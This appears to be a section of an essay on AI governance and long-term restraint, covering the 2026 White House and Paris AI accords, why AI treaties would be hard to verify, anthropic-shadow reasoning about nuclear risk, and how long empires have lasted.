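Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding", as self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Kanchwala confirms in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legal rules. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later each promised to form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards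 in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the accord covers only American companies.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to being able to shut down their models, including during training, and to supporting independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies agree to share warnings about serious incidents and explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. The ministry lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc adds that the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

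On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He could not compel governments to act, and he leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so someone else will have to pursue the request.

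The American export rule of November has legal force but does not restrain American developers. As written, the AI agreements of 2026 are therefore closer to the scientists' statement of 2015 than to New START.

States would also be more tempted to break a binding treaty on AI than they were to break the Antarctic Treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, note that a commission advised the US Congress in 2024 to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Violations would be fairly visible as long as developers needed huge data centres. Barnett suggests that if nobody trusted the other methods of monitoring, states could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. But once a state had trained a forbidden model, it could hide a copy almost anywhere, so the treaty would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention.

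### Counting only the survivors

Decades without a nuclear war are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because if restraint had failed badly enough, nobody would be left to study the failure. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 has been either 0.1% or 2%, and that both were equally likely at the start. The chance of 77 years without a nuclear war is about 93% at the lower risk and 21% at the higher, so the lower risk now seems much more likely. This inference is weaker if a war would have left fewer people alive to make it.

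| People left to ask after a nuclear war, compared with no war | Chance that the risk was 0.1% |
|---|---|
| As many | 81% |
| Half as many | 73% |
| A tenth as many | 58% |
| None | 50% |

Even a full-scale war would probably have left many survivors, so the last row is too extreme. Some philosophers reject the whole correction, which would restore the 81%, because they think a person's own existence is already evidence for a safer world.

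Close calls during the Cold War suggest that luck played some part in avoiding nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine's captain apparently considered firing a nuclear torpedo before another officer persuaded him not to.

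Agreements that people can break without killing everyone give a less distorted picture of restraint, because people survive to record the failures. People have broken the rules on biological weapons, CFCs and edited embryos. Humanity survived all three breaches, and the CFC breach was largely reversible.

States also choose which treaties to sign. The political scientist George Downs and two colleagues argued in 1996 that states mostly comply because they sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The good record of the Antarctic Treaty may therefore be weak evidence of how governments would behave under a treaty that required them to give up a galaxy.

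### How long unified empires have lasted

Single authorities have not lasted long either. The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman found in 2011 that 41 ancient empires survived for an average of about 220 years. Their lifespans fitted an exponential pattern, in which an old empire is as likely to fall in a given year as a young one. An authority that followed this pattern would have a 98% chance of lasting five years, a 26% chance of lasting 300 and a 1% chance of lasting 1,000. Those odds are much better than those of the arms treaties, but far too low for the longer periods proposed for the reflection.

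Many empires fell to outsiders, which a world state would not have, but some broke up from within. China's Tang dynasty lost control of much of its territory to its own military governors before it ended in 907.

Two empires also tried to keep their people at home. Japan's shoguns banned their subjects from travelling abroad in 1635, on pain of death, and kept the country largely closed until American warships arrived in 1853. These restrictions outlasted every treaty in the table, and a power outside the shoguns' control brought them to an end. China's Ming dynasty banned private trade by sea in 1371 and did not relax the ban until 1567. Smugglers ignored it throughout, at times with the help of local officials and powerful families. The dynasty could survive widespread smuggling, but a ban on intergalactic probes that was broken as often would fail almost at once.
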